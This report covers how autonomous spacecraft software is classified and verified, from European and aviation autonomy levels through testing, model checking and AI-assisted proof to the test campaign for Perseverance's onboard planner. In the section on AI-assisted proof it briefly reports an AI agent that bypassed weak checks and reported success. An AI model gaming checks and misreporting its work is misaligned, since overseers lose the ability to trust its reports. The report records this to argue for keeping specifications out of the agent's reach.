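Operators must be able to disable each autonomous function separately. In normal operations, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again, even if the spacecraft changes mode. ECSS also requires protection against operators changing fault-management settings by accident, which could mean requiring one command to unlock a setting and another to change it. This protection wouldn't have helped Hitomi, because its operators sent the wrong thruster settings deliberately, believing they were right.

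The ability to disable a function is a weaker safeguard than ground approval. Operators can disable the function before a risky phase or after learning of an error, but not in time to stop a thruster firing that ends before the telemetry reaches Earth.

Failure detection must be independent of the functions that normally monitor and control the spacecraft. ECSS gives the example of detecting attitude faults with different sensors from those the attitude controller uses. Hitomi's safe-mode decision had no such independent check.

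A related rule requires fault management to wait for consecutive samples or compare redundant readings before it reacts to a measurement. On the battery planner's spacecraft, a single corrupted voltage reading could then not cause a switch to battery B. But samples from a miscalibrated sensor would all be wrong in the same way, and repeating a check does not correct a limit that is too low. ECSS therefore also requires engineers to set limits that avoid false alarms without compromising safety. NEAR's team failed to do this for its engine burn.

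When the spacecraft changes its own configuration, for example by switching to spare equipment, the maximum time this takes must be deterministic, meaning fixed and known in advance. The change must also end in a state that operators can identify unambiguously. After a fault response, the final configuration must also be deterministic.

A scripted response can satisfy these rules easily, but a planner may have more difficulty. If the battery planner always produces the same remedy from the same inputs, its final configuration is arguably deterministic, even if nobody predicted it. A planner that could choose randomly between two remedies would break the rule. A search for a remedy that could run indefinitely would also break it, unless the software stopped the search at a time limit and used a stored response.

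The spacecraft must also report every significant action it takes on its own, including any that changes its configuration or requires a response from the ground. Anomaly reports must give the time and the data that led the software to detect a problem. Such a record could have helped investigators explain NEAR's later thruster firings.

Engineers can turn many of these requirements into tests with a clear pass or fail. For example, they can disable a function, change the spacecraft's mode and check that the function stays off, or they can inject one bad sample and check that nothing happens. But the requirements do not specify how much testing each autonomy level needs, whether the spacecraft follows a stored schedule (E2) or replans its own activities (E4). Each mission selects and adapts the requirements it needs.

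The software's criticality class determines the amount of verification, and that class does not depend on the E level. In the European system, authority affects verification only indirectly, when a project removes a human check that had been lowering the class. The operability standard also limits when such a check can count, because it forbids designs that need the ground to react faster than a minimum time set for the mission. If that time is 12 hours, a project can't sensibly claim ground approval as a safeguard against a fault that destroys the spacecraft within two hours.

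### Aviation's levels of human involvement

Aviation regulators face the same problem with AI in cockpits and control towers. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, described four levels of AI in a paper for a September conference:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Role of the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Non-decisional information automation | Collects and analyses information | Does not interact directly with the AI, which has no link to decisions |
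| 1. Augmentation and assistance | Supports information gathering, analysis or decisions | Makes the decisions |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3. Advanced automation | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Under EASA's scheme, Level 1 software advises, while software at Levels 2 and 3 can act. At Level 2 it acts under human supervision, and at Level 3 it acts with little or none. A satellite in continuous contact with its operators could be at Level 2, but the same software on a Mars orbiter would be closer to Level 3 while the orbiter is behind the planet, because nobody could intervene.

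EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance in June, and comments closed on 12 August. Earlier guidance covered Levels 1 and 2, and the new issue adds Level 3, the highest level, where the human user may be remote or absent. The agency's first proposed formal rules still cover only AI at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply those rules to particular areas of aviation.

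EASA wants assurance to be proportionate to the safety risk and to "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system", so the level alone does not determine how much evidence a developer must supply. It suggests that a tool aviation organisations use in their work may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

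### Advice that people follow automatically

EASA emphasizes reliance because a classification based on authority can miss cases where software formally needs permission but the people who grant it approve almost everything. In Skitka's experiment, students followed about 65 percent of the computer's wrong instructions. If operators approved wrong thruster commands at that rate, advisory software would have most of the practical effect of software that can act on its own, but might receive much less verification.

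MIL-STD-882E addresses part of this problem. It puts software in category 2 if operators must respond to its display immediately with a predetermined action, because they have little chance to question it. Software that gives urgent advice therefore gets the same index as software that controls the thrusters under an independent monitor. But software that makes routine proposals, which operators could study for hours, would not qualify for category 2, even though automation bias also affects people who have plenty of time.

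The definition of category 4 leaves a larger gap. It covers safety-related information when no operator action is needed to avoid an accident. If the spacecraft is stable and the software wrongly recommends a thruster firing, doing nothing would be safe, so the software appears to fit category 4. Yet an operator who followed its advice could destroy the spacecraft. A careful assessor might call this safety-critical information for a critical decision, which belongs in category 3. But that category assumes redundant protection, and the standard has no obvious place for non-urgent advice that is dangerous to follow and has no such protection.

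The objection applies less to the other standards. Under NASA's first criterion, software can be safety-critical because it contributes to a hazard, whether or not a person gives the final command. Under ECSS's scheme, a project that overestimates its reviewers can place the software at most one class too low. Even then, all 30 of the clauses counted earlier would still apply to the most severe functions.

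Standards could classify all advice as if the software were acting. This would be safe but expensive. Projects would get no reduction in verification for keeping ground approval, so they could have less reason to pay for operators to review proposals. This rule would also give no credit for the checks engineers made on Claude's rover routes with a simulator and better images.

A better rule would base the reduction in class on the share of hazardous proposals that reviewers stop. A lower class is easy to defend if they stop 95 percent, but if they stop only 35 percent, the project should classify the software as though it fired the thrusters itself. The reduction should also depend on how well reviewers catch errors that could destroy the spacecraft, such as a burn based on a wrong estimate of its balance.

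## Which methods can verify decisions that cannot be listed in advance?

A fixed command sequence has few possible paths, so engineers can run all of them on a testbed, which is a simulator or hardware replica used to test flight software before it is used in space. A planner that reacts to time, temperature, energy and failures has far more paths. Ten decision points with three possible outcomes each produce 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, paths. At one minute per run, a computer could test them all in 41 days. But if each decision could also happen at any of five times, the planner would have about 577 billion paths, and testing them all would take about 1.1 million years.

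When no one reviews each plan before a planner acts on it, engineers need evidence about plans it has not yet made. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) divides the methods for producing this evidence into three groups. Testing runs the software, informal methods such as design reviews rely on people's knowledge, and formal methods use analysis or systematic search to prove specific properties.

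### Testing a sample of the cases

Scenario testing runs the software through situations that engineers choose, usually a normal mission and then variations with faults or extreme conditions. Boundary testing tries values on either side of a limit. If the battery planner has to act below 24 volts, tests at 24.1 and 23.9 volts would expose a reversed comparison or a mistyped limit. They would not show what happens if the voltage drops while the spacecraft is turning, unless engineers had thought to test that combination.

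Engineers can cover combinations more systematically by choosing runs that together include every possible pair of outcomes. In the example with ten decision points, 15 well-chosen runs are enough. They would expose any fault that depends on only two decisions, but could miss a fault that needs three particular outcomes together.

Monte Carlo testing runs a simulation many times, drawing temperatures, delays and sensor errors at random for each run. It can estimate how often the software fails, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If one of the 59,049 paths is faulty, 3,000 random runs have only a 5 percent chance of hitting it. It also can't correct a bad model, such as the parachute model that understated how violently Schiaparelli would swing. Adaptive stress testing looks for rare failures more efficiently by steering the simulation towards conditions likely to cause them. However,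 engineers can't read a failure rate directly from the results, because the simulated cases don't occur with the same frequency as they would in flight.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, combined several of these methods to test a neural network that kept a small satellite's sensor pointed at a target while avoiding the Sun. Before trying it in orbit, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight that added attitude control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

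These were closed-loop tests, in which the simulator works out the effect of each command and feeds the new situation back to the software. Traditional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data instead, so they can't show how one decision affects the next. In orbit, the network kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, and the satellite behaved much as it had in the ground tests. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so it is good evidence that the simulators were realistic, but not that engineers could have predicted the flight exactly.

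No amount of sampling can prove that software is free of errors. Chien cites surveys of the errors that remained after release: 0.1 per thousand lines of code in the Space Shuttle's flight software, 0.2 at leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, a program of 100,000 lines would still contain 10 to 140 errors after release.

### Reviewing the design and the code

In a hazard analysis, specialists start from a harm, such as an overheated instrument, and work backwards to what could cause it, including which commands, and what would stop those commands. They don't need to list every plan, because thousands of different plans may endanger the instrument in the same way. The analysis only covers hazards that someone has thought of, and it can reveal that a safeguard is missing without showing that an existing one works.

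Static code analysis tools examine source code without running it. They can find mistakes such as reading memory that the software has not yet filled, including on paths that no test has reached. NASA's Curiosity rover team used four of them. But such tools can't check whether a decision is sensible. The limit that made NEAR abort its engine burn was a valid number, so a static analyser would have had no reason to flag it.

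Model checking searches every state that a simplified model of the software can reach, looking for violations of a stated rule. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks. Suppose two ten-step tasks share a processor. Their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, but if the model tracks only how many steps each task has completed, there are 11 × 11 = 121 states. The checker covers all the orders by visiting those states. If it finds a violation, it produces the sequence of steps that led there.

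The advantage shrinks as the model grows. Ten such tasks would have about 26 billion states, and any variables the tasks use would multiply that number. Engineers therefore leave out details, and a complete search proves only that the simplified model obeys the rules they wrote down. If the computer runs out of time or memory before the search finishes, the search can still find errors but can't show that there are none.

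### The Remote Agent's deadlock

The Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space One in May 1999, is a good test of these methods because engineers used most of them and still missed an error. The software had a planner, a diagnosis program and an executive that carried out plans by running several tasks at once.

Its testers began with the expected mission scenario and varied it. Over 18 months they found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs, mostly on simple testbeds. The most realistic testbeds were in heavy demand and a single run could take days, so the team used them only for the expected scenarios and some tests of timing and performance.

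In 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried model checking on part of the executive. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, according to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, but each search took no more than 20 seconds.

The executive's tasks used locks to reserve parts of the spacecraft's state, so that one task couldn't turn off a camera that another was using. The group checked whether each task released its locks before it ended, and whether the executive stopped every task that relied on a locked condition if that condition failed.

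The search revealed five errors. One merely wasted computing time, but the other four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks running at the same time take their steps in certain orders. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

On 17 May, the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. The next morning, according to SpaceDaily, it failed to shut down the ion engine as expected. The executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft was healthy and other parts of the software were still running. Two tasks had become deadlocked, each waiting for the other:

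1. Task A checked for a new event and found none, so it prepared to sleep until one arrived.
2. Before A went to sleep, task B signalled an event.
3. A went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. B waited for a signal that A would send only after waking up.

The remedy was to make checking and going to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt. The Ames group had found the same error in a different part of the executive two years earlier and recommended the same remedy. But after the 1997 check, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody model-checked it. The group had set out to evaluate the technique and didn't have the resources to model the whole executive.

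Testing also missed the deadlock, which did not occur in more than 300 hours of running the software on JPL's flight system testbed. Muscettola, a member of the Remote Agent team, said in an article by McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. If those runs had resembled the flight, that many without a failure would suggest, by the rule of three, a failure rate below one in 1,000. But the order in which tasks carry out their steps depends on the operating system and what else the computer is doing, and the team had not anticipated the conditions that arose in space.

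Engineers found the cause that afternoon and wrote a correction, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not had enough testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On 21 May, the uncorrected software ran for another six hours and met its remaining objectives. This was a reasonable risk because either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with a single command.

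The Ames group then tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to colleagues, who built a model and found the deadlock within a weekend. However, the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error in the full program without those clues.

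### Several layers on Earth Observing 1

Deep Space One carried its autonomous software for a short experiment, but NASA's Earth Observing 1 satellite used its own for more than 12 years. The software analysed images on board to detect events such as floods and volcanic eruptions, and planned further observations without waiting for the ground. NASA intended a six-month trial, but the software worked so well that it remained the mission's primary operations software until 2017.

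It contained more than 100,000 lines of code, and its engineers relied mainly on tests and reviews. Specialists in each part of the spacecraft studied more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm it. For each hazard, they proposed safeguards in the operating procedures, the planner, the executive and the basic flight software. The team built every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of effort, so several layers often enforced the same flight rule, an operating limit that no command or plan may break. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, give two examples:

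| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules the two commands together, within the limit | Schedules turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and turns it off if necessary | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
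| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Enters safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun |

The engineers also checked the planner's model of the satellite, which described what each activity needed and what it would change. They gave the planner old observation requests and compared its commands with those that operators had actually sent. If two commands came out in a different order, for example, the model might lack a rule. This method used the operators' knowledge with little effort, but it could reveal only missing rules that had mattered in past observations.

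Even so, the software had problems in flight. Tran and colleagues describe four:

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | The software did not analyse an image of Alaska | A timing bug made a successful processing step look like a failure |
| 15 July 2004 | The satellite did not start sending its images to Earth | The model required a correct transceiver voltage before switch-on, but the reading was valid only afterwards |
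| 31 January 2005 | The planner deleted a scheduled ground contact | Operators had switched on the transceiver for an extra contact, which conflicted with the planner's model |
| 26 February 2005 | The executive told an instrument cover to close twice | A busy processor was slow to record that the cover had closed |

None of these problems harmed the satellite, and the layers sometimes limited the consequences. In April 2004, the planner had already committed to an image analysis when the step before it appeared to fail, but the executive blocked the analysis. In July, the executive also blocked the deletion of the stored images because it had no record of a successful transmission. Operators then started the transmission manually.

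In all four cases, the software was too cautious or repeated a harmless command, so the cases are weak evidence about how well the layers would have stopped a dangerous command. Unnecessary caution can also harm a mission. Earth Observing 1 could lose a ground contact with little harm because a satellite in low orbit typically has about eight a day, but some deep-space missions have only one every few weeks.

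The most common errors were in the model of the satellite. The project had no high-fidelity testbed, and its simulators were built on several incorrect assumptions. For example, the testbed it did have lacked a transceiver, so the simulated voltage always matched that of a satellite with its transceiver on. The impossible rule therefore passed every test. A static analyser would probably have missed it too, because the code correctly applied a rule that was wrong. The team fixed this problem and the deleted contact by removing the rules responsible. This was sensible, but each removal also lifted a restriction on a system that takes actions, so it needed its own safety review.

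The layers were also less independent than they appear in the first table. Engineers automatically generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's descriptions of activities. One of the satellite's cameras, Hyperion, could stay on for at most 19 minutes. If someone had typed 91 in the planner's description, a check generated from it would have had the same error. The flight software's separate temperature limit could still have shut the camera down. A new layer adds more protection if its limits come from a different source or it uses a different measurement.

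### Four obstacles to formal methods

Formal methods played a small part on Earth Observing 1, and Chien found the same on most other missions with autonomous software. Apart from a few cases such as the Remote Agent and Curiosity, projects used little beyond static analysers. Chien attributes this to problems of specification, representation, tractability and expertise. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced some of these problems more than others.

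A proof needs an exact specification of what the software must do. To prove that a planner makes only valid plans, engineers have to define "valid" and describe the planner's method formally. This takes a lot of work, and the definition or the description may still be wrong.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, used AI language models to help translate 79 real spacecraft requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. In one requirement, a spacecraft changes mode after its rotation has stayed below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. The control software runs every 128 milliseconds, so 44.8 seconds is 350 consecutive cycles. The formula also has to specify that the change happens in the next cycle, which the original wording left implicit.

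The system achieved 85 percent precision and 88 percent recall, so about one in seven of its results was wrong, and it missed about one in eight of those it should have produced. It could save engineers much of the writing, but they would still have to find the errors. It also starts from written requirements, so it can't supply a requirement that nobody thought to write.

Engineers don't yet agree on what to require of some control systems. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), by specialists from American and European space agencies and laboratories, explains that traditional stability margins do not hold for systems that adapt during flight, and that there is no standard measure to replace them. A proof tool can't settle what to require, because engineers must choose a property before they can prove that a system has it.

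A spacecraft's state is hard to represent in many formal tools because it includes positions, pointing directions, battery charge and several kinds of clock, while these tools work best with a limited set of separate values, such as "on" and "off". *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by including uncertainty in the plan. Its method assigns probabilities to the results of each action, then selects the actions with the highest expected benefit among those that meet safety constraints. The team tried it in numerical experiments based on GRACE-FO, a mission that measures Earth's gravity. The guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model. If engineers enter a 1 percent chance for a fault when the true chance is 5 percent, the calculated risk will be too low.

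The number of states can grow so quickly that verification becomes intractable. This remains a serious problem, and *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) examines how model checking copes with larger designs. For neural networks, Hobbs and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that formal methods still handle only small state spaces and short periods of time, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control.

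Dividing the system can reduce the search. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) describes this approach for Gateway, NASA's design for a space station in lunar orbit. Gateway's engineers wrote contracts that state what each component guarantees if the components around it meet certain assumptions. Three components with 100 states each could have a million combined states, but checking them separately might involve only 300. Engineers must then show that each component's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee. For example, if the power system assumes the planner will never run two heaters at once, the planner's contract has to forbid it.

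### What AI-assisted proof changes

Recent work has helped most with the expertise problem. Chien notes that world-class specialists carried out Curiosity's model checking, and few projects can hire such people. AI systems can now do much of the work. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. A separate program then checked 49,280 proof steps. Human supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than in comparable verification by hand.

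For selected parts of the software, the proofs showed that the code met its specification. For the rest, they showed only that it would not fail with errors such as division by zero. The proof program missed some defects, which people found through other tests or by reviewing the specifications. Philipp also found that when the checks were weak, the AI agent tried to bypass them and reported success. A project using this method would have to keep the specifications and the proof program where the agent can't change them.

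Other projects have come closer to flight software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) applied an automated system to three existing programs. With almost no human involvement, the system wrote specifications, produced more than 1,200 computer-checked theorems, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. *AutoSOUP* (2026) uses AI to set up model checking for parts of four embedded operating systems. It looks for memory errors and records the assumptions behind each result, which helps engineers see what the check did not cover.

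An older test on aerospace systems gave more modest results. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a model checker on nine systems from Lockheed Martin. The combination reached 46.5 percent accuracy, about the same as an existing NASA tool but with fewer false alarms. That AI model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

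A proof about a model is of limited use if the flight code behaves differently. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that proves that automatically generated C code matches its specification. NASA's Langley Research Center used it for software that warned of dangerous mode changes on drones, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers still needed randomised tests to check that the software would not crash or use too much time and memory, because the proof covered only the code's logic.

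The Ames group needed 12 person-weeks to build a formal model of one part of the Remote Agent's executive, so it could not repeat the work whenever programmers added code. If an AI system had been able to build and check a new model overnight, the project could have checked the later code for the same error before flight.

Earth Observing 1's transceiver fault would have been harder to prevent because the voltage rule itself was wrong. An AI system could have proved that the software obeyed the rule, but finding the error required comparing the rule with the transceiver's documentation or switching on a real transceiver. A planner that will act without approval therefore needs tests with real hardware even if its code has a complete proof. Perseverance's engineers had an advantage because they could test their planner against about a year of data from a rover already working on Mars.

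## How was the Perseverance rover's planner verified before it took control?

On 5 October 2023, more than two and a half years after Perseverance landed on Mars, engineers began letting it run its own daily schedule. Software called the On Board Planner decides when the rover starts each activity, warms its motors and instruments, and sleeps. Unlike the AI model that planned two drives for JPL in December 2025, the planner runs on the rover, and nobody approves its schedules before the rover carries them out.

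Before the planner took control, the rover followed a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) notes that operators allowed generous margins of time and energy because surface conditions can be unpredictable. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities underran their allowances by 28 percent on average. If a drive ended early, the rover stayed awake and drained its battery until the next activity was due. With the planner, it can start the next activity sooner or go to sleep.

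### What the planner may decide

Operators still choose the activities and write the commands for each one. They also set each activity's priority, the hours in which it may run, any activities it depends on, and how far the battery may drain. The project calls the onboard planner and its ground tools Simple Planner (SP). Waldram (2025), in *Operations Rollout*, quotes the project's message to its scientists: "SP just adjusts the time of activities, YOU control the content".

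The planner's first release kept activities in order and could only stretch or compress the schedule. A second release can reorder activities within the operators' constraints and add optional ones if there is enough time and energy. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, report that the last of the capabilities operators wanted came into use in May 2024.

People still review each plan before sending it. The project first considered simulating every way a day might unfold and removing the bad outcomes, but settled on simulating only the most likely sequence. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the constraints usually determine how the day will go, and that operators don't write plans in which the rover might either drive or drill, depending on events. Ground approval therefore covers a range of permitted schedules, and the rover chooses among them. This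 is close to the European level E4, at which a spacecraft replans its own activities, except that people supply the activities rather than just a goal.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes further limits on the planner. It controls the hardware only by starting command sequences that people wrote, as the master sequence did. It can't change the times reserved for communication, and its requests to sleep go through the same checks as commands from Earth. Separate fault monitors track power, battery charge and temperature. Most of these protections already guarded the rover against human mistakes, so a bad schedule is subject to roughly the same protections as a bad command from the ground. Engineers also added monitors for battery charge and errors in the plan.

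### A simple scheduler

The planner goes through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the hours the operators allow and removes any times when the activity would break a dependency, exceed the power limit or drain the battery too far. It then schedules the activity in one of the remaining slots and adds any heating the activity needs. It doesn't consider later activities when it places one, and it doesn't revisit earlier placements.

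The planner can produce a poor schedule because it can't go back and move an activity it has already placed. Suppose two one-hour activities can't overlap. The higher-priority one can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, while the other must start at 10:00. If the planner puts the first at 10:00, it has to leave out the second, even though moving the first to 11:00 would fit in both. Operators can avoid the problem by changing the priorities, but they have to know how the planner works. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the project trained operators to expect most activities to start as early as allowed, even when a later start would save energy.

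In return, the planner has far less to calculate. With 20 activities and five possible slots for each, a search that could revisit every choice might face about 95 trillion combinations, while Perseverance's planner would consider at most 100 placements. The rover needs this reduction because its main processor runs at only 133 MHz and is shared by about 90 software tasks. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a target of less than 30 seconds per scheduling run. The planner averaged six seconds in its first year of use, according to Gaines.

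The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. Between these runs, a simpler program called the plan controller checks the schedule about once a second. It starts the next activity early if the rover is idle and the activity is ready, and delays it if the motors are still too cold. If the delay gets too long, the controller cancels the start and the planner tries to find a new slot.

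The engineers also proved that the scheduler always finishes. They had considered calculating heating times with a root-finding algorithm, which makes successive guesses until one is close enough, but replaced it with a table lookup, which takes constant time. Every part of the scheduler then had limited input to process, so the scheduler had to finish. In their estimate, the fastest-growing part of the work increases with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number could multiply that part by eight. The planner therefore considers only a limited set at a time and holds the rest of a plan's activities, up to 100 in total, in reserve.

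Reich and Chien list this proof among their informal methods. It is an argument about the algorithm, not a computer-checked proof of the code, and it doesn't show that the resulting schedule is safe or useful. But it rules out one serious failure, in which the planner is still searching when the rover needs a schedule.

Verification also influenced which features the engineers left out. Because time passes while the scheduler runs, the planner can't place new activities in the next short stretch of the schedule, called the commit window. A fixed window has to be long enough for slow runs, so it wastes time after fast ones. The team built a model to predict how long each run would take, so that the planner could adjust the window, but dropped the idea because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing. The plan controller could already recover some of the lost time by starting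 activities early.

The flight software includes other features that the project never switched on. For example, the planner could have extended an activity to fill spare time or paused one while the rover communicated with an orbiter. Waldram explains that the benefit of each did not justify the work of verifying it and preparing operators to use it. The rover therefore has less autonomy than its software could provide, which is sensible if each new autonomous feature must be verified separately.

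### The test campaign

Development of the planner began in 2016, and the test campaign began in October 2021, eight months after landing. For the first release, engineers verified 154 requirements through 32 verification activities, each a group of related test cases. They kept a matrix showing which activities supplied evidence for each requirement, often more than one.

The test engineers reviewed the proposed test cases with the software's developers and tried them on a quick simulator. The engineers then ran the cases formally and searched the warnings, event records and simulated telemetry for anything they could not explain. The campaign's leaders had to approve the results before the team could count them as evidence. The tests used four testbeds, each more realistic than the one before.

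| Testbed | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Drafting and refining test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests, at six to eight times real speed |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computers | Tests of timing, and of heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Complete activities, such as driving and taking images |

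The slower testbeds were necessary because a workstation can't reproduce the flight computer's timing. A timing problem had caused the Remote Agent's deadlock.

Tests sometimes changed the requirements. The engineers had planned to add the reserve of waiting activities in the second release, but system-level tests showed that plans covering several days needed more activities than expected, so they added it earlier. They tested it with a plan of 20 activities, of which the planner could consider 10 at a time. One activity's allowed hours had already passed when the plan began, and the planner replaced it with the eleventh activity, as required.

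The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. The time needed to warm a motor depends on the time of day, neighbouring activities can share the heat, and another unit takes control when the main computer sleeps. At some hours, it is too cold to heat a device enough.

Engineers resolved some anomalies by correcting the software and repeating the test that had exposed the fault. They then reran a large share of the earlier tests on the next software release. For other anomalies, they chose a workaround, such as a new flight rule. A flight rule can take less work and carry less risk than changing the code, but the fault remains and safety depends on operators following the rule.

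Reich and Chien's later tally differs slightly, presumably because they grouped the items differently. It lists 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, 59 problem reports, and 139 requirements and guidance items. With so few test cases, the campaign's value came from choosing them to cover each requirement.

### One dependency test

Because the planner can move activities, operators need to stop it from, for example, taking post-drive images before the drive. They do this with dependencies. One activity can require that another has succeeded, that it has finished, whether or not it succeeded, or that it has either finished or is not in the schedule. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with five activities:

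| Activity | Condition for starting |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | None |
| C | A has succeeded and B has finished |
| D | C has finished or is not scheduled |
| E | D has finished or is not scheduled |

The test ran as follows:

1. The planner made a schedule that included A, B and C.
2. The test engineer sent a command that made A fail.
3. The planner revised the schedule. C could no longer meet its condition, even if B finished, so the planner removed it.
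4. D could still run because C was no longer scheduled, and E could run after D.

The software would have failed the test if it had run C anyway, or if it had dropped D and E along with C. The first error could be dangerous. For example, if A stowed the robotic arm and C was a drive, the rover might set off with its arm extended. The second error would only waste time, but possibly most of a day. If D and E had each required the activity before them to finish, A's failure would have prevented all three remaining activities.

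The engineers also tested the case in which A succeeds and C should run. They chose this arrangement because the driving team intended to use it on Mars.

A related test covered a reference to an activity that did not exist. Activity B could start if A succeeded or if X was not scheduled, and the plan contained no X. The second condition was literally true, but the software is required to treat any condition about an unknown activity as false, presumably so that a mistyped identifier can't start anything by accident. The engineers made A fail after the planner had committed to B, then repeated the test with the condition about X as B's only condition. A plan that had worked on Mars would be unlikely to contain such a mistake, so replaying old plans might never have tested this rule.

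### Why scenarios were not enough

Engineers had tested earlier planners, including the one on Earth Observing 1, mainly with scenarios. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover was far more complex than those satellites, its surroundings changed more than conditions in orbit do, and its activities were less predictable.

On Mars, the planner has made between 5 and 55 schedules per sol (Martian day), averaging about 16. Each new schedule can change the rest of the day, so the team could not simulate every outcome and instead tested each capability separately, such as managing the battery, waking and sleeping, or responding to a fault.

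Separate tests can miss problems that occur only when capabilities interact, so the engineers also took plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and converted them for the new planner. These plans covered driving, sampling, and remote and close-up observations. The engineers could give the simulator realistic temperatures, battery levels and activity times because the rover had already recorded them. For a period of long drives between sols 385 and 410, they also compared how far the rover would have driven under each system.

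The project intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, which vary conditions at random, but dropped them because it had real plans and data. Reich and Chien add that such tests "would have been critical at landing". Dropping the tests was reasonable, since real records preserve connections that random draws can miss. For instance, a cold morning both lengthens heating and drains the battery.

However, the 500 sols of records covered only about three-quarters of a Martian year. A condition that arises on one sol in 1,000 had only a 39 percent chance of appearing in them. The rover had also collected them while following fixed timetables, whereas the planner would move activities to other, perhaps colder, hours. Random variations on the real plans could have covered some of these gaps, but engineers would have needed time to judge the results.

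### The handover

In July and November 2022, operators rehearsed with the planner on the rover on Earth. The second rehearsal included its first drive. Between May and July 2023, the team gave the planner control of Perseverance itself in three trials:

1. For about 30 minutes, the planner ran dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started some early or late and stopped others that ran too long, and the team checked that it could deactivate a plan.
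2. The planner again ran dummy activities, but also worked around communication periods, put the rover to sleep, woke it, and heated devices both while it was awake and while it slept.
3. The planner controlled the rover for an entire sol and ran real engineering and science activities.

All three trials succeeded, but three are too few to estimate the failure rate well. Waldram explains that the main aim was to confirm that the software worked as expected on the real rover, so that the far larger number of ground tests would count as evidence of how it would perform on Mars.

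The project also had to prepare its operators. More than 150 staff took a course of seven sessions with over ten hours of material. From 2 to 14 August 2023, operators carried out a readiness test with realistic shifts, staffing and tools. They planned one sol, ran it on the rover on Earth, and used the results to plan the next. The test fully met 18 of its 19 objectives and partially met the other, which concerned heating that continued from one plan into the next.

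For about six months after the switch, an extra specialist in the control room helped other operators understand the planner and check its results. The old system remained available, and Hazelrig and colleagues list reasons for going back to it, including planning shifts that continued to run too long and gaps in the simulator's checks on commands. They were especially wary of heating problems, and wrote that even a slight sign of one would probably lead the mission to return to fixed sequences.

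### Results on Mars

Problems with the planner have not forced the mission back to the old system. Operators have used fixed sequences for special cases such as software updates and the solar conjunction of November 2023. The figures below come from Reich and Chien and from two talks by Chien, both titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025 and 2026).

| Under the planner's control | By 29 January 2025 | By 25 September 2025 | By December 2025 |
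|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Activities requested by people | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

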